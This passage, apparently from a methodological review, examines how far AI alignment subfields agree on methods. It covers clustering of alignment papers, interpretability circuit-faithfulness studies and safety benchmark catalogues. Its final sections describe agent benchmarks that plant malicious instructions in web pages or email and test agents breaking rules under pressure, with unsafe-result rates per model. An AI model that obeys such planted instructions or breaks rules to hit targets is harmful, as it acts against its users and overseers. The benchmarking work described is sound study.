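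Roytburg and Miller write that the fields' empirical standards are almost entirely disjoint, with safety relying on adversarial red-teaming and ethics on audits for bias. The network data are not evidence for this, because they don't include how anyone tested a model. Moreover, much interpretability work and most agent foundations work don't rely on red-teaming.

The same analysis with five labels would be more useful here. Roytburg and Miller's keyword list already sorts safety terms into themes, including evaluation and interpretability. The sample would still include little theory, since it contains only conference papers.

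### Clustering by vocabulary

In *Understanding AI alignment research*, Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) studied alignment research itself. They gathered papers, posts, books, newsletters and interview transcripts, and analysed the two largest consistent sources, which were 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum and 707 arXiv papers. They extracted the posts in March 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

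Kirchner and colleagues fed each title and abstract into SPECTER, a model that turns a scientific document into 768 numbers. For posts, many of which had no abstract, they used the first two to five paragraphs instead. SPECTER's developers had trained it to give similar numbers to papers that cite each other, so it captures some citation habits as well as vocabulary. The researchers then used the k-means algorithm to divide the documents into five clusters. They chose each cluster's name by looking at its most prolific authors, and checked the name against the cluster's most frequent words.

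| Cluster | Subject | Articles | Most prolific author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alignment | Systems that act, usually trained by reinforcement learning | 567 | Levine, 55 |
| Alignment foundations | Formal and conceptual groundwork | 988 | Armstrong, 154 |
| Tool alignment | Systems that turn inputs into outputs, such as language models | 593 | Steinhardt, 20 |
| AI governance | Politics, economics and ethics of advanced AI | 383 | Kokotajlo, 21 |
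| Value alignment | Learning and respecting human preferences | 670 | Armstrong, 54 |

The cluster sizes add up to 3,201, which is more than the 2,845 documents in the two sources, and it isn't clear why. Only "alignment foundations" corresponds closely to one of today's communities. Interpretability, safety evaluation and scalable oversight had no clusters of their own. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the number of clusters partly by judgment.

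They found that work on foundations, governance and value alignment appeared mostly on the forum, and work from the two more applied clusters mostly on arXiv. Forum posts usually had one author and seldom more than four, while some arXiv papers had over 60. Some of the difference in author counts came from the forum's software, which did not let all users add co-authors until 2019. A co-authorship network would therefore understate how much early theorists collaborated.

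The three most prolific authors in the foundations cluster account for up to 35 per cent of its articles. Counting methods per article would largely have measured those three people's habits, and the cluster might have looked standardized simply because the same people wrote so many of the articles. Counting each author once would guard against this.

Kirchner and colleagues state that similar text within a cluster "does not imply similarity in methodology". They gave their model, SPECTER, no methods sections. A classifier trained on SPECTER's embeddings only partly separated alignment papers from the other papers they cited, scoring 0.75 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The classifier still helped find papers that the manual search had missed. In the original data, the number of arXiv papers fell sharply after 2019, but with the additions it grew about as fast as the number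 of forum posts.

Two reviews of the formal literature found different groupings. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, searched three bibliographic databases for papers up to 2019 and counted article keywords to list the most popular "tools and techniques". The top three were "machine learning" (3,052), "classification" (2,089) and "deep learning" (1,910), and "fuzzy systems" had 929. The journal with the most technical safety papers was *Expert Systems with Applications*. Searches for terms like "robustness" evidently returned much engineering research that few alignment researchers would consider part of their field.

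*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers found by November 2023. Software mapped which terms appeared together in titles and abstracts and produced four clusters: human and social concerns, safe reinforcement learning, supervised learning, and adversarial attacks. These clusters differ from Kirchner and colleagues' at least partly because the review excluded forums and included arXiv only through a search outward from 11 influential papers.

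Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also read the papers in full and sorted them by methodological approach, which comes closer to measuring method than any of the networks do. The largest category was algorithms tested by experiment. About 10 per cent of papers offered algorithms with mathematical proofs, often without experiments. They observe that the tested algorithms often lack the guarantees found in theoretical work, which suggests different standards of success. But the categories are broad. An attack on an image classifier and a technique for making a model forget its training data both count as applied algorithms, although the researchers may share no procedures.

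### Coding what papers report

Navaie's pilot, mentioned earlier for its finding on independent checks, compares specific practices across sub-areas. It covers four papers on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers), three on red-teaming and safety evaluation, two on mechanistic interpretability and one on robustness. Navaie alone coded each paper for five yes-or-no markers, using a codebook registered in advance.

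| Marker | Papers out of ten | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case or adversarial results | 4 | 17–69% |
| Transparency and disclosure | 1 | 2–40% |
| Independent verification | 0 | 0–28% |
| Explicit residual risk or uncertainty | 9 | 60–98% |
| Complete reporting | 1 | 2–40% |

The fourth marker was easy to meet because it required only a substantive limitations section. All four papers on red-teaming and robustness met the first marker by reporting worst-case or adversarial results, but none of the six on RLHF and interpretability did. Navaie concludes that worst-case evaluation is concentrated in a few sub-communities and has not become general practice.

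Such a clean split is unlikely to be due to chance. If four of the ten papers had the marker and it were unrelated to sub-area, they would be exactly these four once in 210 times. But red-teaming is adversarial testing, so a paper on it is almost certain to report adversarial results, as Navaie also notes. The four positive cases therefore reflect how we name the sub-area more than they reflect its standards.

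The six negative cases are more informative, because researchers in those areas could also look for worst cases. An RLHF researcher can attack the trained model, and an interpretability researcher can search for inputs on which a proposed explanation fails. If they don't, the practice is local. But six papers are too few to establish this. Although none of the six looked for worst cases, the true rate could be as high as 39 per cent. For interpretability alone, with only two papers, it could be as high as 66 per cent.

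A fairer test would use markers that don't describe any sub-area's subject matter, such as independent verification and limitations sections. The pilot found no independent verification in any sub-area, including red-teaming, while limitations sections were nearly universal. The sub-areas look much alike on these two markers, though they share only the easy practice of writing a limitations section and the absence of a more demanding one.

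A separate audit by Navaie scored eight influential papers from the same four areas, including InstructGPT and the GPT-4 technical report. Each paper received a score from 0 (absent) to 2 (fully met) on each of eight principles. A second person scored three of the papers, which gave 24 scores to compare. The two coders agreed on 83 per cent of these, with a weighted kappa of 0.79. This shows that two people can apply the scale similarly, but three papers are a very small sample for estimating its reliability.

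The two red-teaming papers averaged 1.5 for adversarial evaluation, while the RLHF and interpretability papers scored 0. As Navaie argues, the audit and the pilot strengthen each other because they used different samples and instruments, but only weakly, since the same researcher designed both and both give red-teaming papers higher scores because of their topic.

The scores for transparency are more useful, because any paper could release its code and data. The red-teaming papers scored 0, the RLHF papers averaged 0.75, and the single papers on interpretability and robustness each scored 1. This might reflect different norms of disclosure, but it might equally reflect commercial secrecy, because one of the two red-teaming papers was a company's report on a closed model. According to the audit's summary, independent verification scored near zero in every group, but the averages were 0.75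 for RLHF and 1 for interpretability and robustness. A score of 1 on this principle means strong internal checks but no independent one, so the scores still give little sign of outside verification.

Neither exercise has a category for scalable oversight, agent foundations or conceptual work. RLHF is related to scalable oversight, but most RLHF papers don't address the central difficulty of scalable oversight because their human raters can judge the answers themselves. The markers would need rewriting for theory. An independent check of a theorem might be a computer-verified proof, and "worst-case results" could describe almost any theorem that holds for all agents of some type.

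The full study, which is to cover at least 30 papers with two coders for each, had not appeared by early December 2026. Thirty papers split equally among four groups would leave only seven or eight in each. If a practice were absent from all eight papers in a group, its true rate could still be as high as 32 per cent. Bringing that limit below 10 per cent would take 35 papers per group, or 175 for all five communities. That is only slightly more than the 152 papers in the audit of satellite-image models, so a small team could readily do a proper comparison.

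## Interpretability: coded reviews and shared test tasks

Nobody appears to have coded a large sample of alignment's own interpretability papers, but language researchers have coded a neighbouring literature. Unlike most alignment communities, interpretability also has a few small tasks that many groups study on the same model. These two kinds of evidence show fairly clearly what interpretability researchers share and where they differ.

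### What 337 papers on grammar have in common

*The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviews experiments on how language models handle syntax, the rules for combining words into sentences. It covers interpretability work from language research, so it is only a proxy for alignment work. Researchers in both areas use many of the same techniques but start from different questions.

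The team found 636 candidate papers by searching Google Scholar and following citations to and from six earlier reviews. They removed studies of other kinds of neural network, papers with no experiment on syntax, and blog posts and theses. This left 337 papers that appeared by the end of July 2025. For each paper they recorded 32 variables, such as the models, languages and methods. They coded 28 of these by hand and used an AI tool to help extract the other four, but people decided the final labels.

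BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, supplied 30 per cent of the 3,074 results in the database. Four models (BERT, two of its relatives and GPT-2) supplied 62 per cent. These percentages count results rather than papers, and the average paper contributed nine results. The figures also combine several years. BERT and its relatives dominated the early studies, but models that predict the next word, as GPT-2 does, have since become more common. BERT's high share therefore partly reflects an earlier agreement among researchers that no longer holds.

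Methods varied much more than models. Graichen and colleagues classed 140 of the papers as mechanistic and found more than 80 specific methods in them, even after merging some similar ones. They regard this variety as healthy in a young field. It suggests that procedures have not settled, but the number is hard to interpret because papers often combine several methods and the labels mostly follow the papers' own terms.

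Only 42 of the 337 papers used a benchmark, but most of those used the same one. BLiMP, which presents pairs of sentences such as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks" and checks whether the model gives the grammatical one a higher probability, appeared in 29 papers. It accounts for 64 per cent of the 45 benchmark uses the review lists, and the effective number of benchmarks is about 2.1. BLiMP therefore looks close to a standard among papers that used a benchmark, but it appeared in only 9 per cent of all the papers. The most common benchmark in the AI routing research described earlier had more than twice that share, and reviewers of that research called it highly fragmented.

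Papers that used the same benchmark were not always comparable either. The team could use BLiMP scores from 25 papers, but 14 of these gave only an average, without scores for each grammatical category.

Only 19 per cent of the studies used interventional methods, in which researchers change something inside the model and observe the effect. Even if all of these studies were mechanistic, more than half of the 140 mechanistic papers did not intervene. "Mechanistic" here means only that the researchers looked inside the model, whereas alignment researchers usually expect an explanation to hold up in experiments on the model's components.

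One sign of a changing standard is that probing, in which researchers train a simple classifier to read some property from a model's internal activity, has lost ground since 2022. According to an influential critique from that year, a successful probe shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it. The number of studies that probed BERT-like models fell from 27 in 2022 to 11 in 2023. Research on syntax was declining overall by then, but probing's share of the methods also fell, so the overall decline can't fully explain the drop.

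The reviewers also tried to pool the mechanistic findings, which is a demanding test of whether a literature has common procedures. When they grouped the papers by method and grammatical phenomenon, the groups were too small and too varied to combine, so they counted how many papers reported clear evidence of syntactic knowledge (79 per cent). Papers can all report success without measuring the same thing, and publication bias makes reports of success more likely.

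### The main methods in applied interpretability

*Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is closer to alignment. It surveys papers that use mechanistic interpretability to change or improve language models, and tags each paper with the main method it used to locate the relevant components, so each method's share can be calculated. "Alignment uses" in the table covers the survey's headings for safety and reliability, fairness and bias, and persona and role. The other uses are improving a model's capability or efficiency.

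| Main method | What researchers do | All entries (233) | Alignment uses (69) | Other uses (164) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude analysis | Rank components by the size of their weights or activity | 104 (45%) | 17 (25%) | 87 (53%) |
| Causal attribution | Change components and measure the effect | 58 (25%) | 31 (45%) | 27 (16%) |
| Probing | Train a classifier on internal activity | 27 (12%) | 10 (14%) | 17 (10%) |
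| Gradient detection | Estimate how sensitive the output is to each component | 16 (7%) | 4 (6%) | 12 (7%) |
| Vocabulary projection | Translate internal activity into words | 13 (6%) | 4 (6%) | 9 (5%) |
| Circuit discovery | Find a connected set of components | 12 (5%) | 2 (3%) | 10 (6%) |
| None given | – | 3 (1%) | 1 (1%) | 2 (1%) |

Magnitude analysis and causal attribution together account for 70 per cent of the entries, overall and in each group, but a different one of the two is more common in each group. The overlap between the groups is 0.67, excluding entries with no method. If both groups used each method at the same rate, samples of this size would give an average overlap of about 0.89, so the difference is probably real. Two sets of papers that both count as mechanistic interpretability can therefore differ in how often they use each method, even when the coding allows only six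 broad methods.

The alignment papers' preference for causal attribution is encouraging if one thinks explanations should rest on interventions. Their 45 per cent is not directly comparable with the 19 per cent in the syntax review, because Zhang and colleagues chose papers that put interpretability to practical use, and such papers have more reason to intervene.

The survey also groups papers by how their methods are used rather than by the research community that produced them. It lists two classic mechanistic interpretability papers under "efficient training", one on the attention patterns that let models continue repeated text and the other on how a small network learns modular addition. Counting only the 69 entries under alignment would therefore leave out both papers from a tally of alignment's interpretability research.

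A broad tag can also cover very different work. Magnitude analysis, for example, applies both to papers that rank neurons to prune a model and to papers that look for features related to deception.

### A sentence about two people

The best place to look for agreement on actual experiments is a task called indirect object identification. A 2023 paper by Wang and colleagues introduced it as a test case for explaining GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer language model with about 124 million parameters. The model receives an incomplete sentence such as "After Ana and Tom sat down, Tom passed the salt to" and must predict the next word, "Ana". To get this right, it has to detect that "Tom" has appeared twice and output the other name.

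Wang and colleagues explained this behaviour with a circuit, a subset of a model's components and the connections between them that is thought to perform a particular task. The components are usually attention heads, which move information from one word's position to another's, and the blocks that process information at each position. In this circuit, "name-mover" heads copy a name to the end of the sentence, and "S-inhibition" heads stop them from copying the repeated name.

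This is close to what Kuhn meant by an exemplar, because other researchers now use the solution in their own work. *MIB*, for example, tested some of its methods only on the attention heads that Wang and colleagues had identified. Other researchers use the published circuit as a reference answer, and judge an automated method by whether it finds a circuit as good.

Researchers also share the software around the task. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, Sawant and Krejčí (2026) name TransformerLens as a key practical tool for this kind of experiment, though they don't count how many papers use it. Much of an experiment now comes ready-made. For *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) loaded GPT-2 Small through TransformerLens, took a sparse autoencoder (a tool that splits a model's activity into more readable features) from a widely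 used public release, and looked up the features' meanings in an online catalogue. The main run took ten minutes on a laptop. The task probably became standard in large part because such experiments need little time or computing power.

Their results also show a weakness in the standard. Researchers usually treat the objects that change hands in the test sentences as interchangeable, but GPT-2 Small failed far more often with one of them. It answered 79.7 per cent of the 300 sentences correctly overall, but failed on 42 of the 45 sentences (93 per cent) with "the keys" and only 19 of the 255 (7 per cent) with the other seven objects. Across five random samples of sentences, the failure rate for "the keys" was never below 75 per cent.

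Without those 45 sentences, the model's accuracy would have been 92.5 per cent. *MIB*, which uses its own generated sentences, reports 92 per cent for the same model on the same task. The two figures may be close by coincidence, because the papers also use different names and sentence patterns. Still, the model's accuracy can differ by 12 points between two papers that both describe their test as "GPT-2 Small on indirect object identification", even before anyone applies an interpretability method.

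Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi at first had an appealing explanation for the failures. The autoencoder feature most strongly associated with them was labelled "cryptographic keys", which suggested that the model had confused two senses of the word. But switching the feature off did not restore the right answers (accuracy went from 6.7 to 4.4 per cent), and a different feature had the strongest association in four of the five samples. The explanation therefore failed, although the behaviour itself was robust. It would have passed under a looser standard of evidence, and the team argues that controls like these should be routine.

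A shared problem at least lets researchers correct one another. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe three successive papers on small networks trained on group operations, a kind of abstract arithmetic. The first paper proposed an account of the algorithm the networks had learned. The second argued that this account was incomplete and offered another, and the third found both incomplete and gave a broader account that included them. This looks a lot like normal science, and it was possible because all three groups worked on the same kind of network and agreed well enough on what would count against an explanation.

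### A benchmark for the methods themselves

A single example can't show whether a method works in general. *MIB*, published in 2025 by 23 researchers from about a dozen institutions, was an attempt to replace one-off comparisons with a standard. Its first track compares methods for finding the best circuit for a task, and its second compares methods for finding where a model represents a particular intermediate quantity, such as the "carry" in an addition.

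The developers chose indirect object identification and arithmetic with numbers of up to two digits because interpretability researchers had studied both tasks heavily. They added simple multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object and the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, a set of school science questions, because researchers had barely studied them. The second track also uses an existing task about the attributes of cities. The models are GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. Each sentence comes with fixed altered versions, because the choice of alteration largely defines what the experiment measures. Final scores come from a hidden test set so that nobody can tune a method to the answers.

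To test a circuit, researchers run the model on a sentence but replace the signals outside the circuit with signals from an altered sentence that calls for a different answer. If the circuit really does the work, the model should still give the original answer. The usual measure of this is faithfulness:

f = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(model) − m(empty))

Here m is the gap between the model's scores for the original answer and for the altered sentence's answer. If the gap is 4 for the full model and −4 when every signal comes from the altered sentence, a circuit with a gap of 2 has a faithfulness of 6/8, or 0.75.

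A circuit can also score above 1. If it leaves out components that work against the right answer, its gap might be 6, for a faithfulness of 1.25. Whether that is better than 0.75 depends on the circuit's purpose. If the aim is to find the parts that help the model succeed, 1.25 is better. If the aim is to describe everything the model does, including the parts that work against the right answer, the two scores are equally good, because each is 0.25 away from 1. *MIB* reports that researchers had used "faithfulness" for both aims, and that some studies had selected components for one aim and then scored the circuit for the other.

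They therefore split the measure in two. Both versions test circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1 per cent of the model's connections to all of them, so that no one can make a method look better by choosing a convenient size. The integrated circuit performance ratio is the area under the faithfulness curve, and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance is the area between the curve and 1, and lower is better. The table gives the distance for indirect object identification on two models.

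| Method | GPT-2 Small | Qwen-2.5 0.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice of connections | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Patching each connection in turn | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Attribution patching (estimates the effects from gradients) | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| The same, with a more accurate estimate | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Learning which connections to keep | 0.03 | 0.03 |

On GPT-2 Small, the four serious methods were almost tied. On Qwen, patching each connection did little better than random choice. The developers suggest this was partly because the method is so slow that they ran it on fewer examples. Even so, a researcher who tested the methods only on GPT-2 Small, the field's favourite model, would have seen little difference between them. The more accurate version of attribution patching did best on average across tasks and models.

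In the second track, the best method was a supervised one, which learns where to look from a proposed description of the algorithm. Sparse autoencoders did no better than the model's individual neurons. For example, in the search for where Llama-3.1 stores the position of the right answer to a multiple-choice question, the supervised method averaged 77 per cent, single neurons 66 and sparse autoencoder features 58. No method convincingly found the carry in addition problems, perhaps because the models don't use one.

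There is little public evidence that researchers have adopted *MIB*. Barez and colleagues cite it as a source of standardized tasks. Zhang and colleagues list it among several benchmarks but say there is still no consensus on metrics. One recent experimental study of circuits cites *MIB* but uses its own selection of tasks and scores.

GPT-2 Small may also stop being the field's most widely shared model as researchers take up harder tasks. It answered 92 per cent of the indirect-object sentences correctly, but only 6 per cent of the colour questions, 3 per cent of the science questions and none of the additions. Because it almost always fails at three of the benchmark's four main tasks, researchers can't use it to study how models do them.

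### Same circuits, different winners

The experimental study just mentioned, *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), is the most direct test of whether interpretability researchers agree on what counts as success. It examined whether faithfulness can identify the better of two circuits when nearly everything else is the same.

They used four tasks with published circuits: indirect object identification, completing a range of years, completing the documentation of a computer function, and forming acronyms. They also used ten partly artificial models whose mechanisms are known by design. They made alternative circuits of the same size by swapping some of each published circuit's components for others, and collected more circuits of that size from four automated search methods.

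They then measured every circuit's faithfulness on 100 prompts, using three methods that papers in the field use to replace the signals outside a circuit. Resampling takes the signals from another prompt, mean replacement uses their average over many prompts, and zero replacement sets them to zero. The main score measured how closely the circuit's next-word probabilities matched the full model's.

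To judge the rankings, they used 100 other prompts and counted how often each circuit gave the same answer as the full model. For ranges of years, they counted valid completions instead. This check always used resampling. They called a pair of circuits misranked if the one with higher faithfulness did worse on the check. They kept the circuits, prompts and check the same and changed only the replacement signal.

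| Pairs of rival circuits | Misranked with resampling | With mean replacement | With zero replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% |
| Ranges of years | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% |
| Function documentation | 5.6% | 12.7% | 18.6% |
| Acronyms | 7.8% | 20.2% | 33.8% |
| Circuits from automated search, all four tasks | 18.0% | 27.6% | 41.2% |

On the task involving ranges of years, a laboratory that used resampling would nearly always choose the better circuit, while one that used zeros would do about as well as chance. In the pairs misranked using zeros, the preferred circuit did worse on the check by an average of 25.5 percentage points.

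With resampling alone, the misranking rate for circuits from automated search ranged from 13.2 to 24.4 per cent, depending on the search method, but the average loss in the misranked pairs was only between 0.9 and 2.0 percentage points. On a task like indirect object identification, with 100 prompts each tested with three sets of replacement signals, one point is three answers out of 300. Many of these pairs were probably close to ties, and chance alone would misrank some of them.

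The results for means and zeros need a different caution, because the final check used resampling and so was bound to favour scores that also used it. If the check had used zeros, resampling might have looked like the unreliable choice. Geng and colleagues interpret the reversals as failures to recognise the better circuit. To support this, they restored some of the full model's original signals outside the circuits, which corrected the ranking in 96 of 100 selected pairs. The search was generous, allowing up to 50 attempts per pair, but a correction counted only if it held on new prompts.

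Two groups could use the same model, task, prompts, circuits and scoring formula and still disagree about which circuit is better because one replaced the removed activations with averages and the other with zeros. For the study of convergence, it doesn't matter much which replacement is right.

The team also tried two other common scores, but this did not remove the problem. In 1,354 (8 per cent) of 15,948 comparisons between circuits found by automated search, the worse circuit did better on all three scores. Researchers who report several scores as a precaution can therefore still get the wrong answer from all of them.

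The study also casts doubt on using published circuits as the standard for judging new methods. The circuit for indirect object identification matched the full model on 99 per cent of the held-out answers, but the one for function documentation matched on only 34 per cent, and three of the four search methods found circuits that did better on average. Geng and colleagues sensibly treated the published circuits as starting points that might be improved on. Scoring a new method by how closely its circuit resembles the published documentation circuit would penalise the method for finding a better one.

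### Artefacts, procedures and standards

Barez and colleagues describe the same problem across mechanistic interpretability. A circuit may consist of attention heads and processing blocks in one paper, learned features in another and single neurons in a third. Each kind needs different checks, so it isn't obvious which paper explained more. Researchers judge sparse autoencoders by how well they reconstruct a model's activity, circuits by how well they reproduce its behaviour, and steering methods by how much they change that behaviour, although people use all three to control models.

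The review also finds that papers often omit simple baselines, such as random activity or a purely behavioural test, and report carefully chosen examples without saying how often the method fails. Many methods depend on training settings and random seeds, but papers seldom report the effects of these. These findings are experienced researchers' judgments, not counts, so they can't show how common such omissions are. But they agree with the syntax reviewers' count, which found that most BLiMP papers left out the detailed scores.

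Several groups have proposed different remedies. *MIB* offers two measures of a circuit's faithfulness. Zhang and colleagues would pair each main measure with a check for side effects. For example, if a method makes a model refuse more harmful requests, they would also test that the model doesn't refuse harmless ones. Barez and colleagues propose five dimensions, including stability across random seeds and whether an explanation helps people predict what a model will do.

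Some of the differences go beyond emphasis. Barez and colleagues discuss a ratio much like faithfulness, treat values above 1 as a complication, and point to a version that keeps the result between 0 and 1. *MIB* rewards values above 1 in its performance ratio, so a circuit could gain credit there for a result that the bounded version rules out.

Interpretability has converged mainly on artefacts. Researchers can use the same small models and software, and at least one task that nearly everyone in the field would recognise. This agreement is strongest for GPT-2 Small, which is too weak a model for studying much of what researchers now want to explain.

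Procedures have converged only in outline. Mechanistic researchers in alignment largely accept testing an explanation by replacing part of a model's activity, but they differ on what to replace it with, and the choice can reverse a result. Standards of success have converged least. The growing use of interventions and the move away from probing suggest some movement towards stricter evidence, but researchers who agree that a circuit should be faithful have not yet agreed on what faithfulness means. Another shared model would do little to resolve this, but a common rule for replacing the signals outside a circuit would probably help more and would need no new software.

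## Safety evaluation: benchmark catalogues and reuse of evaluation software

Safety evaluators can reach a common standard more easily than interpretability researchers, because they can all run the same benchmark. Many have built their own instead. The community may have no common measure, or it may have a few widely used benchmarks and many others that hardly anyone runs. Counting benchmarks isn't enough to tell which is true, since most fields have many that are rarely used.

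### A catalogue of 195 benchmarks

*AISafetyBenchExplorer* lists 195 safety benchmarks released between 2018 and 2026 and sorts them into four tiers: 7 Popular, 68 High, 94 Medium and 26 Low. The paper concludes that the field has many usable benchmarks but few that everyone has adopted.

The High, Medium and Low tiers describe a benchmark's complexity, such as whether it involves attacks or subjective judgments. The Popular tier overrides them. A benchmark goes there, however simple it is, if it is a clear community standard or has enough citations. One that just misses the threshold goes into one of the other tiers, which don't record how widely researchers use it. Seven of the 195 benchmarks met the criteria for Popular, but we can infer little from that proportion about how much of the field's work relies on them.

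A catalogue also counts the benchmarks researchers have created, not the evaluations they have run, so it doesn't measure how evenly the benchmarks are used. If researchers used all 195 equally, the effective number of benchmarks would be 195. If one benchmark accounted for half of all evaluations and the other 194 shared the rest equally, the effective number would be about 4.

Citation counts give some idea of how widely a benchmark is used. AdvBench, a list of harmful requests for testing jailbreaks, has over 2,600 citations, although it has appeared only as an arXiv preprint. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* presents this as a warning about building on work that nobody has formally reviewed. The citation count is also the catalogue's best evidence of a shared core of benchmarks. But the paper that introduced AdvBench also introduced a well-known automated attack, and many researchers cite it for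 the attack or as background, so the number of papers that tested models with AdvBench is probably well below 2,600.

The catalogue labels 137 of the benchmarks' GitHub repositories (70 per cent) and 96 of their Hugging Face datasets as stale. This label is weak evidence of disuse. A fixed test set keeps new scores comparable with old ones, and researchers can run a popular benchmark for years without anyone editing its code. A stale repository is a problem if the code no longer runs or if known errors remain uncorrected.

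### A common recipe

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, looked at how 210 safety benchmarks work. They searched arXiv and the main conferences on machine learning, language processing and fairness for papers with "benchmark" and a term such as "safety", "bias" or "red teaming" in the title or abstract. They then removed by hand the papers that did not introduce a safety benchmark. Their definition of safety covers any harm from AI, so the sample includes much work on fairness and privacy that alignment researchers might not consider part of their field.

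Two authors first labelled ten benchmarks separately, compared their labels and clarified the rules. The team then divided up the collection, and a second author checked each person's work. They coded in batches and looked for saturation, the point at which further cases reveal nothing new. After 160 benchmarks, batches of 10 to 15 revealed no new patterns, and the team continued to 210 to make sure.

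Saturation is a sensible rule for deciding when a list of patterns is complete, but it does not make the sample representative, so the percentages could change with a different selection of papers. The figure of 210 is also not an estimate of how many safety benchmarks exist. Yu and colleagues advise readers to treat their exact counts as indicative.

| Feature | Benchmarks (of 210) |
|---|---|
| Uses fixed data prepared in advance | 186 (89%) |
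| Covers only known risks with predefined tests | 170 (81%) |
| Relies mainly or only on a pass/fail rate | 166 (79%) |
| Tests isolated, single-turn exchanges | 143 (68%) |
| Bases definitions on an established framework or outside standard | 79 (38%) |
| Grades severity of harm and justifies the grades | 14 (7%) |

For most of these benchmarks, researchers write a fixed list of prompts, send each one to the model once and report the percentage of acceptable replies. The counts imply that at least 75 of the 210 benchmarks combine fixed data, a pass/fail rate and single-turn exchanges. Researchers who have never run each other's benchmarks have built very similar ones. In interpretability, by contrast, researchers often share a model and a task but use different procedures.

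The benchmarks do not, however, share a definition of failure. Only 38 per cent base their definitions on an outside source, so two teams can both report a pass rate while using different definitions of harm.

Much of this shared design also comes from machine learning in general, where a benchmark has traditionally been a fixed test set with a single score. Safety researchers may have inherited it without agreeing that it suits safety evaluation. The counts pool benchmarks from different years, so they show that the benchmarks are similar but not whether they have become more similar over time.

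### Forty benchmarks for agents

AI agents can run code, send email and use other software, so designing a test for them involves many choices besides what to ask. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, compared 40 benchmarks that test how agents behave. They searched four scholarly databases between January and March 2026, followed citations from three early benchmarks, and classified each benchmark by six design choices.

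The table gives the most common option for each choice. The last column is the effective number of options, calculated from the published counts the same way as the effective number of tools. A value near 1 means nearly all the benchmarks made the same choice.

| Design choice | Most common option | Benchmarks (of 40) | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realism of the setting | Sandbox (isolated test environment) | 34 | 1.4 |
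| How to score | Fixed rules | 28 | 1.9 |
| What the agent can do | Use a limited set of tools | 26 | 2.1 |
| Whether to measure usefulness | Safety only | 24 | 2.2 |
| What to judge | Single actions | 16 | 3.3 |
| Source of the danger | Material the agent reads | 13 | 4.4 |

The benchmarks are most similar in where they test agents and differ most in where the danger comes from. They differ on the source of danger mostly because they study different problems, all of which a field needs to test. Some plant malicious instructions in a web page or email, while others ask the agent to do something harmful or give it a reason to break rules.

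The disagreement about what to judge is more clearly methodological. Sixteen benchmarks check whether the agent took a particular forbidden action, 10 look at the outcome of the whole task, 11 look for patterns across many scenarios, and 3 try to measure an underlying disposition. The benchmarks also differ in whether they measure usefulness. An agent that refuses every request would look perfectly safe on the 24 that measure only safety.

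These figures depend on categories that Li, Fung and colleagues defined, and on initial coding that appears to have been largely one person's work. The "sandbox" category covers a wide range of artificial environments, so 34 benchmarks can share the label without sharing any software. The category boundaries are also uncertain. The paper describes language-model judges as the dominant approach to scoring, but its coding puts 7 benchmarks in that category and 28 under fixed rules.

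Benchmark methods are more alike within a topic than across topics. Benchmarks for planted instructions mostly use sandboxes, limit the agent's tools and evaluate single actions. All six benchmarks on attacks against an agent's memory use sandboxes, evaluate single actions and let the agent plan for itself or keep information between steps. Twelve of the 40 benchmarks use attack success rate or a variant as their main metric, and nearly all of those twelve test attacks, but researchers calculate the rate in different ways.

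The number of agent benchmarks grew from 2 in 2023 to 40 by early 2026, with the fastest growth in 2025. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* suggests that the field is moving from proliferation to consolidation, because its count of new benchmarks peaked at 57 in 2023, fell by 18 per cent in 2024 and fell further in 2025. That decline may instead reflect a shift to agent benchmarks, or the catalogue may be less complete for recent years. Even a real decline in new benchmarks would not show that researchers were reusing old ones.

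### Do model rankings carry over?

The variety of benchmarks would matter less if they all ranked models in the same order. Li, Fung and colleagues tested whether they do by comparing 12 models on four benchmarks. AgentHarm tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks that a user requests. AgentDojo and InjecAgent plant malicious instructions in material that the agent reads. ODCV-Bench tests whether an agent breaks ethical or legal rules under pressure to meet a target. The team ran samples of cases from AgentHarm, AgentDojo and InjecAgent, and used published scores for ODCV-Bench.

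The table shows the percentage of unsafe results for five of the models.

| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 100 | 0 | 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6 | 100 | 0 | 12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 100 | 0 | 45 |
| Grok 4.20 | 74 | 40 | 2 | 67 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | – | 92 | 42 | 16 |

The team measured agreement across all four benchmarks with Kendall's W, which is 1 when every ranking is identical and averages 0.25 when four rankings are random. They report a W of 0.10 for the 11 models with complete results. Recalculating it from the published scores, with tied models sharing a rank, gives about 0.19. Both values are below the random average, so neither shows agreement.

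Some of the disagreement is expected because the benchmarks test different risks. A model can refuse a malicious user's request and still follow malicious instructions on a web page. Low agreement between AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench would not mean that either measured its own risk badly.

AgentDojo and InjecAgent offer a fairer comparison because both test whether models follow planted instructions. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro failed every AgentDojo case but no InjecAgent cases, so the benchmarks differ greatly in difficulty for current models. The results show little about whether the two would rank models' safety in the same order, because 10 of the 12 models tied on InjecAgent with no failures.

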